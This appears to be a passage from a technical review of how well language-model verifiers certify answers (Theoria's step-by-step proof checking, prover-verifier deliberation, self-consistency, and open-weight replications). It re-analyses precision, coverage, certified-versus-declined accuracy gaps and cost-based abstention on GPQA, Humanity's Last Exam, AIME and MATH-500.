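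They checked the differences with McNemar's test, which suits cases where two methods judge the same questions. It ignores questions on which both methods released a correct answer, or neither did, because these do not favour either method. If b is the number of questions on which only Theoria released a correct answer and c the number on which only the judge did, the test statistic is

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c).

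Two equally good methods should have similar values of b and c. For Theoria and Opus, the published counts imply that both are 23, so χ² is 1/46, or 0.02, and the p-value is 0.88. For Codex, the counts are 15 and 16, so χ² is 0 and the p-value is 1. These values match the published results, but only if Theoria has 97 correct certifications, so the tests appear to use the solver's own answers and not Theoria's final ones.

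A high p-value does not show that the methods are equally precise. Theoria and Opus each certified six wrong answers that the other did not. An exact version of the test on these 12 errors would give a p-value below 0.05 only if one method had made at least ten of them, so a moderate difference in precision would probably go undetected in a sample of this size.

### Different errors, and a combination that needs the key

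Saldivar and Slivinski argue that Theoria is still useful because it makes different mistakes from the holistic judges. They measure this with the Jaccard index, the number of errors that two methods share divided by the number that at least one of them makes. Theoria shares two of 14 errors with Opus, an index of 0.14, and four of 11 with Codex, an index of 0.36. Their explanation is that a step-by-step check and a holistic reading expose different kinds of error.

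The counts give only weak support to that explanation. All three methods judge largely the same 30 wrong answers, so they make "different mistakes" when they accept different wrong answers. If two methods each accepted eight of the 30 at random, they would share 2.1 on average, and Theoria and Opus share two. Theoria and Codex share four, more than the 1.9 expected by chance. The two holistic judges also share four errors, out of 11. If the format of the check were the main cause, these two judges should have more errors in common than Theoria and Codex, because they use the same format.

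Whatever the cause, low overlap makes combining methods worthwhile. Accepting an answer when at least two of the three methods accept it gives 102 correct out of 109, a precision of 93.6%. Both precision and coverage are slightly higher than for any of the three methods alone. Requiring all three to accept raises precision to 97.0% (65 of 67) but reduces coverage to 36.2%. These rules use only the methods' verdicts, so anyone can apply them to new questions.

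The "oracle" combination takes all the answers that either of two methods certified and picks the best 105, which requires the answer key. Saldivar and Slivinski report 100% precision for every pair and conclude that the two methods never fail on the same problem. But their list of errors includes two questions on which all three methods failed. Precision was 100% because each pair certified more than 105 answers in total, and at least 105 of them were correct.

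The same procedure would give 100% without any verifier, because the solver answered 155 questions correctly and a person with the answer key could pick 105 of those answers. This oracle result is an upper limit on what a selector could achieve with the available answers. It provides no evidence that a usable selector could reach that limit.

### Letting the judge decide when to abstain

Matched coverage is somewhat artificial, since a holistic judge would not normally aim to certify exactly 105 answers. Saldivar and Slivinski therefore ran Opus again with instructions to certify only when highly confident and otherwise to abstain. It certified 148 of the 185 answers, and 134 of those were correct, which gives a precision of 90.5% at 80.0% coverage. Theoria's precision was 91.4% at 56.8% coverage.

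Saldivar and Slivinski stress that the judge released 14 wrong answers and Theoria only nine, but the judge also released 38 more correct answers. They point out that ten of the 52 answers that the judge certified and Theoria declined were wrong. The other 42 were correct, so Theoria declined about four correct answers for each wrong one in this group.

The judge also has the larger asymmetry. Of the 37 answers it declined, 16 (43.2%) were wrong, compared with 9.5% of those it certified. The ratio is 4.6 (Saldivar and Slivinski print 4.7) and the gap is 34 points, against 3.6 and 20 points for Theoria when both groups contain the solver's own answers. Yet the judge certified 14 of the solver's 30 wrong answers (47%), while Theoria certified only eight (27%). When a selector declines only the most doubtful answers, a large share of them are wrong, even if it certifies many other wrong answers.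 The selector that certifies more errors can therefore have the larger asymmetry, so comparisons at different coverages need some other basis.

### Putting a price on a wrong answer

One basis is the cost of a mistake. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses L points and a declined question scores 0. If the probability that an answer is correct is p, releasing it earns p − L(1 − p) points on average. This is greater than 0 when

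p > L/(1 + L).

This is Chow's rule in a different notation. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) assigns a loss of 1 to a mistake and c to a rejection, so the system should answer only if the probability of its most likely answer exceeds 1 − c. The two versions agree when c = 1/(1 + L). For example, L = 4 corresponds to c = 0.2 and a threshold of 80%. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses the same threshold to show that the decision is the same whether the probability is 88% or 96%. A verifier can therefore follow the rule without estimating exact probabilities, as long as it can tell whether an answer's probability exceeds the threshold.

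Some benchmarks for language models include such a penalty in their scores. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of factual knowledge, uses L = 1, and *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), on systems that look up documents before answering, uses L = 4. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes telling the model the required confidence t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. A required confidence of 75% then means a penalty of 3 points, although the paper prints 2.

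On the 185 HLE questions, the solver without a verifier has 155 correct and 30 wrong answers, the abstaining judge has 134 and 14, and Theoria has 96 and 9.

| Penalty L | Confidence required | Answer everything | Abstaining judge | Theoria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 155 | 134 | 96 |
| 1 | 50% | 125 | 120 | 87 |
| 4 | 80% | 35 | 78 | 60 |
| 9 | 90% | −115 | 8 | 15 |
| 19 | 95% | −415 | −132 | −75 |

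Two methods score equally when the penalty for a wrong answer, relative to the credit for a correct one, equals the difference in their correct answers divided by the difference in their wrong answers. The judge overtakes the unfiltered solver at (155 − 134)/(30 − 14), or about 1.3, and Theoria overtakes the judge at (134 − 96)/(14 − 9), or 7.6. The judge is therefore the best choice for a user who considers a wrong answer two, four or six times as bad as a correct one is good, while Theoria scores higher above 7.6.

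But Theoria's score falls to zero at a penalty of 96/9, or about 10.7, and beyond that it would be better to decline every question. So among these three methods and declining everything, Theoria is the best choice only for penalties between 7.6 and 10.7. Users who need more than 91.4% confidence would need a stricter verifier.

This range depends on very few errors. If one of Theoria's nine wrong answers turned out to be correct, with the judge's counts unchanged, the range would widen to between 6.2 and 12.1. If one of its 96 correct answers turned out to be wrong, the range would disappear, because Theoria would overtake the judge only after both scores were negative. The answer key contains more than enough disputed answers to cause either change.

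Codex and the majority vote, both from the same experiment, beat Theoria's 96 correct and nine wrong answers at any penalty for errors. Codex has 98 correct and seven wrong at matched coverage, and the majority vote has 102 and seven. A more lenient reading of the key doesn't necessarily help Theoria against Codex, because four of Codex's seven errors are on questions for which the favorable count credits Theoria. If both systems gave the same answers there, Codex would have at least 102 correct out of 105 by that standard. Saldivar and Slivinski give no favorable scores for the holistic judges because these produce no step-by-step record, but whether an answer is defensible doesn't depend on how a system certified it.

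Requiring both Theoria and the abstaining judge to accept an answer also looks promising. Excluding the 52 answers that only the judge accepted leaves about 96, of which 92 were correct and four were wrong. This rule would score higher than Theoria for any penalty above 0.8, and higher than the judge for any above 4.2. The exact counts are uncertain because of the apparently misplaced question, and nobody has tested the rule on new data. Still, the results suggest that Theoria may be more useful as a second check on a holistic judge than as a replacement for one.

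None of these scores includes the cost of running the methods or the value of Theoria's written record. Whether that record is worth the loss of coverage depends on whether someone will read it and whether its steps are sound. Checking answers against the answer key can't settle either question.

### Planting errors on purpose

Benchmark results test a verifier only indirectly, because they compare final answers with a key. A correct answer can follow from a bad argument, and Theoria may decline a wrong answer without having found the error. Saldivar and Slivinski therefore also gave the judges proofs with a known error, to see directly whether the judges found it.

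They first wrote down where they expected a step-by-step check to help. A verifier can miss an error because the text it reads does not show it, or because the error is visible and the judge overlooks it. In their notation,

P(miss) = P(not exposed) + P(exposed) × P(judge misses it | exposed).

Rewriting the proof should reduce the first term, because a premise that ordinary prose leaves unstated has to appear as an entry with its own justification. A fabricated citation should also be easier to detect when a judge has to check it against a particular step. Saldivar and Slivinski therefore expected rewriting to help with hidden premises and fabricated citations. They expected little or no advantage for arithmetic errors and real theorems applied where they do not hold, because these are equally visible in both formats.

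The main test used 95 machine-generated proofs, each with one planted error, from 15 fields. GPT-5.5 with web search judged them under two conditions. In one, it examined individual steps with the states before and after each change. In the other, it read the whole proof in a single call.

| Planted error | Proofs | Caught step by step | Caught by holistic judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden premise | 32 | 29 | 20 |
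| Fabricated citation | 20 | 20 | 18 |
| Arithmetic error | 20 | 19 | 19 |
| Circular reasoning | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Misapplied theorem | 14 | 13 | 13 |
| Total | 95 | 90 (94.7%) | 79 (83.2%) |

The step-by-step judges caught 12 errors that the holistic judge missed, and the holistic judge caught one that they missed. An exact McNemar test gives the probability that 13 fair coin tosses would split at least this unevenly. The published p-value of 0.0017 includes only splits in Theoria's favour. Including both directions doubles it to 0.0034, which is still strong evidence of a difference. This is the clearest advantage for Theoria in any of these experiments, and it appears in the two categories where Saldivar and Slivinski predicted it.

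The other half of the prediction was hardly tested, though. In the remaining three categories, the holistic judge missed only two of 43 errors, so a better method had almost no room to improve. The equal results there are consistent with the theory, but they would also be likely if checking individual steps helped with every kind of error. Checking individual steps also used more computation, since it took one judge call per step instead of one for the whole proof.

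A detection rate is also hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate, because a judge that rejected every proof would catch all 95 errors. The test included 15 proofs without planted errors, but Saldivar and Slivinski report no results for them. They do report results for a smaller, hand-written set of 24 flawed proofs and six sound ones. Theoria's judges caught all 24 errors, while the holistic judge missed two of them, both hidden premises. Neither system ended up rejecting a sound proof, but with only six sound proofs, the 95% Wilson interval for the false-alarm rate extends to 39%. On HLE, Theoria declined 58 of the solver's 155 correct answers, or 37%, though some may have been declined before any judge saw the argument.

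The planted errors also seem to have been easier to catch than the solver's own. On HLE, Theoria withheld 22 of the 30 wrong answers (73%), and the abstaining judge withheld 16 (53%). The corresponding rates for planted errors were 94.7% and 83.2%, but they are not directly comparable because the tests used different models and questions. A planted error is a single known flaw in a proof, whereas the solver's mistakes had survived its own reasoning and web searches. Some may have come from misreading the question, in which case Theoria can justify every later step and still certify the wrong answer.

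## Prover-verifier deliberation: equal precision, different gaps, and a gap that reverses

Theoria's judges check a written solution one step at a time. In prover-verifier deliberation, the protocol of Sedoc and colleagues, the verifier questions the solver directly, and certification depends partly on whether the solver keeps its answer. Their results show that the gap between certified and declined answers can reveal little about the certified ones. Two verifiers with the same precision had gaps of 6.6 and 17.3 points. On a harder benchmark, another verifier had a negative gap because its certified answers were wrong more often than its declined ones.

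### How the dialogue works

The design borrows from interactive proofs in theoretical computer science, where a powerful prover tries to convince a verifier with limited computing power that a claim is true. Each round of questions gives the verifier another chance to expose a false claim. If a false claim survives one round with probability q and the rounds are independent, it survives T rounds with probability q^T. For q = 0.5 and T = 12, this probability is about one in 4,000.

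No such guarantee holds for language models, and Sedoc and colleagues do not claim one. A model that misses a flaw in one round may well miss it in the next, so the rounds are not independent.

The prover defends its answer to a multiple-choice question claim by claim, and the answer counts as certified only if the verifier accepts it without revision. The verifier sees the claims and a short argument but not the prover's private reasoning. If the verifier reaches no decision after twelve of its turns, that counts as a rejection.

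One published dialogue is about designing a quick test for a retrovirus, whose genes consist of RNA. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the prover, chose the option of sequencing a DNA copy of the virus's genes and then developing a real-time PCR kit. It claimed that RNA *must* be copied into DNA before sequencing. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model acting as verifier, objected that modern machines can read RNA directly. Sonnet conceded this but argued that copying is the established method in diagnostics, and Haiku accepted. The answer was correct, and it counted as certified even though Sonnet had abandoned one of its original claims, because the protocol lets the prover change its argument as long as its answer stays the same.

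### Results on GPQA Diamond

Sedoc and colleagues tested several pairs of models on all 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, the benchmark that Theoria's 65 questions came from. They published percentages, and the counts below are whole numbers that reproduce them.

| Prover and selection method | Certified: correct / wrong | Declined: correct / wrong | Coverage | Precision | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
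| Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 128 / 24 | 24 / 22 | 77% | 84.2% | 32.0 |
| Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 with a stricter prompt | 116 / 13 | 42 / 27 | 65% | 89.9% | 29.1 |
| Sonnet 4.6 in both roles, single call | 104 / 20 | 52 / 22 | 63% | 83.9% | 13.6 |
| Sonnet 4.6, self-consistency | 130 / 12 | 35 / 21 | 72% | 91.5% | 29.0 |
| Sonnet 4.6, debate | 162 / 27 | 3 / 6 | 95% | 85.7% | 52.4 |
| GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 83 / 2 | 71 / 42 | 43% | 97.6% | 34.8 |
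| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Flash-Lite | 109 / 3 | 78 / 8 | 57% | 97.3% | 6.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5-pro | 144 / 4 | 40 / 10 | 75% | 97.3% | 17.3 |

The stricter prompt tells the verifier to challenge by default and to accept only when it is highly confident that the argument is airtight. Self-consistency here requires all eight samples to agree. In the debate, three copies of Sonnet see each other's answers and revise their own over two rounds, and the method certifies the question if all three agree at the end.

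With Sonnet as the solver, self-consistency released more correct answers and fewer wrong ones than Haiku did with either prompt. Some of this advantage comes from better answers, because the majority answer from eight samples was correct on 83.3% of the questions, compared with 76.8% and 79.8% for the two Haiku runs. Self-consistency also made eight model calls per question, while the Haiku runs made about three and six. The number of calls is only a rough guide to cost, since Haiku is smaller than Sonnet.

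The results for a single pair can also change a lot between runs. In an appendix, Sedoc and colleagues report a "standard" run of the protocol with 93.5% precision at 54.5% coverage, compared with 84.2% precision at 77% coverage in the main table. The appendix run certified 44 fewer answers out of 198, a difference too large to be random variation alone. Some setting probably changed, but they do not explain which.

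GPT-5.4 and its mini version have the highest precision in the table, with only two mistakes among 85 certified answers. About half of the improvement over GPT-5.4's overall accuracy of 78% comes from favouring the easier subject. The mini model certified 60 of the 86 physics questions but only 15 of the 93 in chemistry, and GPT-5.4 was right on 95% of the physics questions and 61% of the chemistry ones. If the mini model had picked the same number of answers at random within each subject, its precision would have averaged about 87%. Theoria's published table was too coarse to rule out this effect of subject choice.

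Sedoc and colleagues suggest that the gap was larger in chemistry (46.2 points) than in physics (9.9) because a verifier can spot a broken chain of steps in chemistry without being an expert, whereas finding errors in physics takes real knowledge. However, GPT-5.4 made only four mistakes in physics, and the mini model declined three of them. Even if all four had been among the 26 physics answers it declined, the gap would have been only 15 points. In chemistry, the mini model declined all 36 wrong answers but also 42 of the 57 correct ones, and a verifier that declines most answers will catch most of the errors whether or not it can identify them.

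### Needless declines

The two Gemini runs have the same precision, so their gaps differ only because of the declined answers. Of the answers that Flash-Lite declined, 90.7% were correct, compared with 80.0% for GPT-5.5-pro. The table below shows how often each verifier declined correct and wrong answers. It also includes two Sonnet runs with nearly equal precision.

| Prover | Verifier | Correct answers declined | Wrong answers declined | Gap (points) |
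|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Flash-Lite | 78 of 187 (42%) | 8 of 11 (73%) | 6.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5-pro | 40 of 184 (22%) | 10 of 14 (71%) | 17.3 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Itself, in one call | 52 of 156 (33%) | 22 of 42 (52%) | 13.6 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | 24 of 152 (16%) | 22 of 46 (48%) | 32.0 |

Both Gemini verifiers declined slightly more than 70% of the wrong answers, but Flash-Lite declined almost twice as large a share of the correct ones. These needless declines raise the accuracy of the declined group and so shrink the gap. In the notation of the odds formula, where β and α are the shares of correct and wrong answers that the verifier accepts, the odds for the declined group are

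D/(1 − D) = A/(1 − A) × (1 − β)/(1 − α).

For Flash-Lite, this is 17 × 0.417/0.727, or 9.75, which matches its 78 correct and 8 wrong declined answers. For GPT-5.5-pro, it is 13.1 × 0.217/0.714, or 4.

Two hypothetical changes to Flash-Lite's results show how much declining correct answers affects the gap. If it had declined the same eight wrong answers but only 41 correct ones, about the same share as GPT-5.5-pro, its gap would have been 14.3 points. If it had instead declined every wrong answer but still declined 78 correct ones, its gap would have been 12.4 points, still below GPT-5.5-pro's 17.3.

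Certifying those 37 additional correct answers would have raised Flash-Lite's precision only from 97.3% to 98.0%, but its coverage from 57% to 75%.

Sedoc and colleagues give two explanations for the small gap, and the counts fit neither very well. They describe Flash-Lite as a verifier that accepts any confident-sounding reply, but it certified fewer answers than GPT-5.5-pro. In chemistry and physics, it declined all six wrong answers, and all 99 answers it certified were correct. Its gaps in these subjects were only 7.8 and 6.9 points because 74 of the 80 answers it declined were correct. All three of its certified errors were in biology, where it accepted three of five wrong answers. The description may fit that subject better.

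They also write that Flash-Lite rejects correct answers at roughly the same rate as incorrect ones. It rejects 42% of correct answers and 73% of incorrect ones, although the second rate is very uncertain because there were only 11 incorrect answers. Flash-Lite's gap between certified and declined answers has a two-sided p-value of 0.06 by Fisher's exact test and a 95% interval of about 0 to 15 points by Newcombe's method. For GPT-5.5-pro's gap, the p-value is below 0.001 and the interval is about 8 to 30 points. The intervals overlap, so the difference between the two gaps is also uncertain.

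According to Sedoc and colleagues, GPT-5.5-pro has the larger gap because it applies pressure for more rounds, averaging 14.3 against Flash-Lite's 1.9. But Flash-Lite also had only one attempt per question, while GPT-5.5-pro had up to six, and a single acceptance without revision was enough to certify an answer. One attempt is limited to 12 rounds, so the 14.3 average must include rounds from more than one attempt on at least some questions.

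Extra attempts give both correct and wrong answers more chances of acceptance. If attempts were independent, six of them would reduce the share of correct answers that Flash-Lite declines from 42% to less than 1%, and the share of wrong answers it declines from 73% to 15%. Real attempts at the same question are not independent, so these figures exaggerate the effect. GPT-5.5-pro still declined 71% of wrong answers after several attempts, which suggests a strict verifier. The retries raised the average number of model calls to about 29 per question. A run with one attempt would show how much of the difference comes from the verifier rather than the retries.

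The Sonnet runs follow the same pattern. When Sonnet played both roles in a single call, the gap was 18 points smaller than with Haiku as verifier. Sedoc and colleagues take this as a sign that a model cannot properly challenge claims it generated itself. But Sonnet declined about the same share of wrong answers as Haiku did, so by this measure it was no more likely to accept its own mistakes. It also declined twice the share of correct answers that Haiku did.

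### Large gaps with almost nothing declined

Debate has the largest gap in the results table, 52.4 points, but it declined only nine questions. Three of the withheld answers were correct and six were wrong. If two of those six had been correct, the gap would have been 30 points. Sedoc and colleagues mark the estimate as unreliable and give a 95% interval of 17.4 to 85.6 points.

Even if the gap were exact, debate would do little as a filter. Multiplying the gap by the share of questions declined gives an accuracy gain of 2.4 points over answering everything. Debate certified 27 of its 33 wrong answers, or 82%. Haiku certified 52% of its wrong answers and raised accuracy by 7.4 points, although its gap was smaller.

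Sedoc and colleagues also list a self-consistency result from Epoch AI for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The model used extended thinking, so its answers are not directly comparable with those in the other runs. Its precision was again 97.3%, but its gap was 60.9 points, nine times Flash-Lite's. The percentages are consistent with 182 correct and five wrong certified answers, and only 11 declined. The gain was 3.4 points, compared with 2.9 for Flash-Lite.

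A small gap can be just as uncertain. Reflexion, in which a model repeatedly criticises and revises its own answer, certified an answer if it stayed the same throughout. It declined 14 questions and had a gap of 4.0 points. Sedoc and colleagues contrast this with gaps of 29 to 35 points for deliberation and conclude that a defensible argument is a better sign of correctness than a stable answer. The 95% interval for Reflexion's gap runs from −17.7 to +29.1 points, so the gap gives little support to that conclusion. Reflexion's small gain of 0.3 points is clearer evidence that it was a poor filter here.

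### Where deliberation and self-consistency agree

Self-consistency and deliberation certified different answers from the same solver. The table compares eight-sample self-consistency with the stricter Haiku run. The two methods can also give different answers to the same question, so each has its own column of correct answers.

| Certified by | Questions | Deliberation's answer correct | Self-consistency's answer correct |
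|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 107 | 103 (96.3%) | 103 (96.3%) |
| Self-consistency only | 35 | 22 (62.9%) | 27 (77.1%) |
| Deliberation only | 22 | 13 (59.1%) | 16 (72.7%) |
| Neither | 34 | 20 (58.8%) | 19 (55.9%) |

Haiku declined eight of the 12 questions on which all eight samples agreed on a wrong answer. Self-consistency declined nine of the 13 that Haiku wrongly certified. Sedoc and colleagues conclude that each method catches a distinct class of the other's errors, and suggest certifying only when both agree. This rule gives 96.3% precision at 54% coverage and doesn't require an answer key.

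The other rows show that Haiku's verdict was informative when all eight samples agreed. In those cases, deliberation's answers were correct 96.3% of the time when Haiku certified them and 62.9% when it declined. When the samples disagreed, accuracy was almost the same for certified answers (59.1%) and declined ones (58.8%). The 59.1% figure comes from only 22 questions and has a 95% interval of 39% to 77%, so a moderate effect remains possible. Still, these results give no reason to release an answer on the basis of Haiku's approval when repeated samples disagree.

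### Certified answers that are worse than declined ones

Sedoc and colleagues also tested three pairs of models on Humanity's Last Exam, where the solvers were wrong on more than half the questions.

| Prover and verifier | Overall accuracy | Coverage | Certified precision | Declined accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 20.1% | 31% | 15.2% | 22.3% | −7.1 |
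| Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 | 40.0% | 67% | 41.4% | 37.1% | +4.3 |
| GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.6% | 52% | 59.0% | 31.0% | +27.9 |

The paper gives a sample size of 513 questions for the GPT-5.5 and Gemini pair, but none for the other two pairs. According to *SCOPE* (2025), the full benchmark mixes multiple-choice and short-answer questions. The prover's instructions require a choice between lettered options, which probably explains why the sample is only about a fifth of the benchmark.

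With Haiku as verifier, certified answers were less accurate than declined ones, though 78% of the declined answers were also wrong. This reversal is not firmly established. If this run also used 513 questions, its percentages fit 24 correct answers out of 158 certified and 79 out of 355 declined, and the 95% interval for the gap (certified minus declined) runs from about −14 points to just above zero. The percentages would also fit a run of only 149 questions, for which the interval is about −19 to +8 points. The evidence that Haiku's approval was not a useful filter here is therefore stronger than the evidence that it was misleading.

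The stronger pair's certified answers were clearly more accurate than its declined ones, but 110 of the 268 certified answers were still wrong. Its gap was four times as large as Flash-Lite's on GPQA Diamond, but its certified error rate was 15 times as high. In one subject, engineering, the gap was negative, with five of 16 certified answers correct compared with five of nine declined ones. With so few questions, a difference this large could easily arise by chance (p = 0.40).

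An "effective verifier" can confirm valid arguments and find errors before it runs out of rounds. The idea comes from Zhang and Sedoc (2025), *Human-LLM Deliberation as an Interactive Zero-knowledge Proof Protocol*, where it originally applied to people checking a model's claims. Sedoc and colleagues argue that the gap reverses because Haiku knows too little to be an effective verifier on the harder benchmark, so it challenges what it partly recognises and accepts what it cannot evaluate.

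The acceptance rates suggest a somewhat different account. Haiku certified 84% of the correct answers and 52% of the wrong ones on GPQA Diamond, but only about 23% and 33% on Humanity's Last Exam. If the main problem were that Haiku accepted whatever it could not evaluate, one would not expect the share of wrong answers it accepted to fall. The bigger change was that it stopped certifying most of the correct answers. Some of those declines may reflect the prover changing its answer, which the published results do not separate from rejections.

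*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models as both solvers and verifiers on 12 benchmarks, and also found that verifiers accepted fewer correct answers as problems became harder. Their ability to reject wrong answers showed no clear trend. The verifiers often solved the problem themselves and compared the results, so a mistake in their own solution led them to reject a correct answer. On hard problems, 39.1% of false rejections contained such a mistake.

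Zhou and colleagues also found a reversal on the hardest questions in a group of reasoning benchmarks that included GPQA Diamond. On these questions, the verifier's balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct answers it accepts and the share of wrong answers it rejects, fell below 50%. This means that the verifier accepted a larger share of the wrong answers than of the correct ones, which is the same condition as a negative gap.

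The solver's ability also affects how well a verifier detects errors. When Qwen2.5-72B checked mathematics, it rejected 68% of the wrong answers from the small model Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weaker models contradicted themselves or made basic mistakes, while stronger ones carried an early error through an otherwise consistent argument. Errors may therefore be especially hard to detect when a small verifier checks a strong prover, as in the Sonnet and Haiku run.

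These findings support the view that a verifier needs some competence in the subject, but not that a stronger verifier always solves the problem. Zhou and colleagues found that more capable verifiers did little better than weaker ones on hard questions. They used older and less capable models than Sedoc and colleagues did, so this limit may differ for newer, more capable models. The three pairs on Humanity's Last Exam are not enough to tell, because both the prover and the verifier change from one pair to the next.

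Negative gaps also occur with ordinary confidence scores. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) studied image and text classifiers that had learned misleading cues. For instance, a model that detects fluid around the lungs may rely on the chest tubes used to treat it, and so miss untreated patients. On photographs labelled by hair colour, abstaining more often raised average accuracy but lowered it for the group where the classifier was already least accurate. Within that group, the classifier's more confident predictions were wrong more often than its less confident ones.

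Their analysis gives every prediction a margin, which is its confidence score, made negative if the prediction is wrong. Raising the threshold removes the predictions with margins close to zero. If the margins follow a bell curve centred below zero, a larger share of the remaining predictions is wrong. With an overall accuracy of 20.1%, for example, accepting the most confident 31% of such predictions would give a precision of only about 4%. Haiku's precision was much higher than that. GPT-5.5 and Gemini had a large positive gap even though GPT-5.5 was right less than half the time, so low accuracy alone does not reverse a verifier's verdicts.

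### A warning that needs an answer key

Detecting a collapse of the gap requires graded answers in both groups, although Sedoc and colleagues call the collapse "a ground-truth-free signal that the verifier has reached its competence ceiling". The protocol itself runs without an answer key, but they could see the reversal only because the benchmark has one. Someone using the same pair on new questions would see Haiku accept 31% of the answers, and could not tell from this whether the accepted ones were better or worse than the rest.

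Coverage can be measured without an answer key, but it is a poor substitute for measuring precision or the gap. GPT-5.4-mini certified answers to only 16% of the chemistry questions in GPQA Diamond, and all 15 were correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, Opus and Sonnet had the highest coverage of the three pairs, 67%, but a gap of only 4.3 points between the accuracy of certified and declined answers.

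Comparing several judges' decisions on the same items can give a limited warning of poor grading without an answer key. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, compared two graders that each chose the better answer or called a tie on 25 pairs of chatbot answers. One reported ten ties and the other three. Corrada-Emmanuel went through the possible totals for each label in the answer key and found none for which both graders could be right more than half of the time on every label. At least one grader therefore missed that standard, but the method cannot identify which.

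The same reasoning applies to two verifiers that judge every answer to be correct or wrong. If they disagree on 40 answers, they have made at least 40 mistakes between them, so one of them has made at least 20. In selective prediction the inference is weaker, because declining an answer may mean only that the verifier is unsure. Corrada-Emmanuel stresses that agreement between them proves nothing. Two verifiers that lack the same knowledge can accept the same wrong answers without raising an alarm.

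The direct solution is to grade a random sample of the new questions, including the declined ones. With 100 graded questions, the margin of error for the gap would be about 16 points at the rates in the Haiku run and about 19 points at the rates in the GPT-5.5 run. A sample of 100 is therefore enough to distinguish a 28-point gap from zero, but a 7-point gap in either direction would take more than 500 graded questions.

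## The same verifier on open-weight models: cost, crashes and unsound proofs

Theoria's first tests used some of the strongest proprietary models available. They did not show how much computation the system needs, why it declines so many correct answers, or whether the proofs it certifies are sound. Gupta and colleagues studied all three questions with smaller open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. On science questions, certification raised accuracy from 56.3% to 87.6%, but voting among repeated answers did nearly as well with the same number of output tokens (the word fragments a model writes). More than half of the attempts that ended without a certificate had crashed, and an outside model rejected about a third of the certified proofs.

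### Gains on three benchmarks

In the strong configuration, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B solves the problems and judges the steps, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b rewrites the solutions as proofs. The budget configuration uses Qwen3-14B in every role. Two other configurations also use a single model throughout, one the larger Qwen3-32B and the other Microsoft's Phi-4. Unlike the solver in the Humanity's Last Exam run, these models could not search the web.

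The test questions were 100 from GPQA Diamond, all 30 from the 2025 AIME (an American mathematics contest with whole-number answers), and the first 100 from MATH-500 (a set of competition problems). Gupta and colleagues ran most configurations three times on the same questions, and the budget configuration four times on GPQA. The table pools the runs. Some counts of correct answers were calculated from the published percentages.

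| Benchmark | Configuration | Solver's first answer correct | Coverage | Certified answers correct | Certified precision | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Strong | 56.3% | 35.0% | 92 of 105 | 87.6% | 31.3 |
| GPQA | Budget | 60.5% | 30.5% | 92 of 122 | 75.4% | 14.9 |
| GPQA | Qwen3-32B | 58.7% | 45.3% | 99 of 136 | 72.8% | 14.1 |
| GPQA | Phi-4 | 44.3% | 8.0% | 18 of 24 | 75.0% | 30.7 |
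| AIME | Strong | 48.9% | 21.1% | 18 of 19 | 94.7% | 45.8 |
| AIME | Budget | 51.1% | 26.7% | 19 of 24 | 79.2% | 28.1 |
| AIME | Qwen3-32B | 45.6% | 31.1% | 20 of 28 | 71.4% | 25.9 |
| MATH-500 | Strong | 96.7% | 86.7% | 256 of 260 | 98.5% | 1.8 |
| MATH-500 | Budget | 95.3% | 74.0% | 212 of 222 | 95.5% | 0.2 |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-32B | 93.3% | 73.3% | 216 of 220 | 98.2% | 4.8 |

Precision on the same 100 GPQA questions ranges from 72.8% to 87.6%, although the verification format is the same in every row. With two other versions of the judges' instructions, it was only 64.8% and 67.8%. The uncertainty around each figure is wide, but the results do not support Saldivar and Slivinski's earlier claim that precision is an intrinsic property of the verification format.

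*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) calls the gain in the last column the verifier gain and uses it to predict what happens when a system repeatedly samples answers from the solver until the verifier accepts one. With enough attempts, the system's accuracy approaches the verifier's precision.

Precision cannot exceed 100%, so the gain cannot exceed the solver's error rate. On MATH-500, the solver in the strong configuration was wrong 3.3% of the time, so even a perfect verifier could gain only 3.3 points. The actual gain was 1.8 points. A verifier can therefore be useful even when the gain in points is small. With Qwen3-32B on MATH-500, certification raised the odds of a correct answer from 14:1 to 54:1, a factor of 3.9. The budget configuration gained three times as many points on GPQA, but its odds only doubled.

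In Theoria's earlier GPQA test, certification by the frontier models multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 3.4. The strong open-weight configuration multiplied them by 5.5, but its precision was ten points lower because its solver started from odds of only 1.3 to 1, compared with 9.8 to 1 for the frontier solver.

When the solver is already accurate, filtering also loses many correct answers for each wrong one it avoids. On MATH-500, Qwen3-32B answered 280 of 300 attempts correctly without verification and 216 with it, while its wrong answers fell from 20 to 4. Verification lost 64 correct answers to avoid 16 wrong ones, so it is worthwhile only if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than four times the reward for a correct one. For the budget configuration, this break-even ratio is 18.5. For the strong configuration on GPQA, where verification avoided 118 wrong answers and lost 77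 correct ones, it is about 0.65.

The budget result is somewhat surprising because Qwen3-14B was checking its own work. Lu and colleagues tested 37 models and found the smallest gains when a model verified its own solutions. The pattern was especially clear for Qwen3 models, which already checked themselves in 96% of their solutions, leaving less for a second check to find. The 14.9-point gain on GPQA may be larger because Theoria requires much more than a single verdict. Lu and colleagues also found that verifiers from a different model family helped more. But when Gupta and colleagues replaced the Qwen3 judges with gpt-oss-20b, precision was 74.1% instead of 75.4% and coverage fell from 30.5% to 19.3%.

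### Three runs of one question

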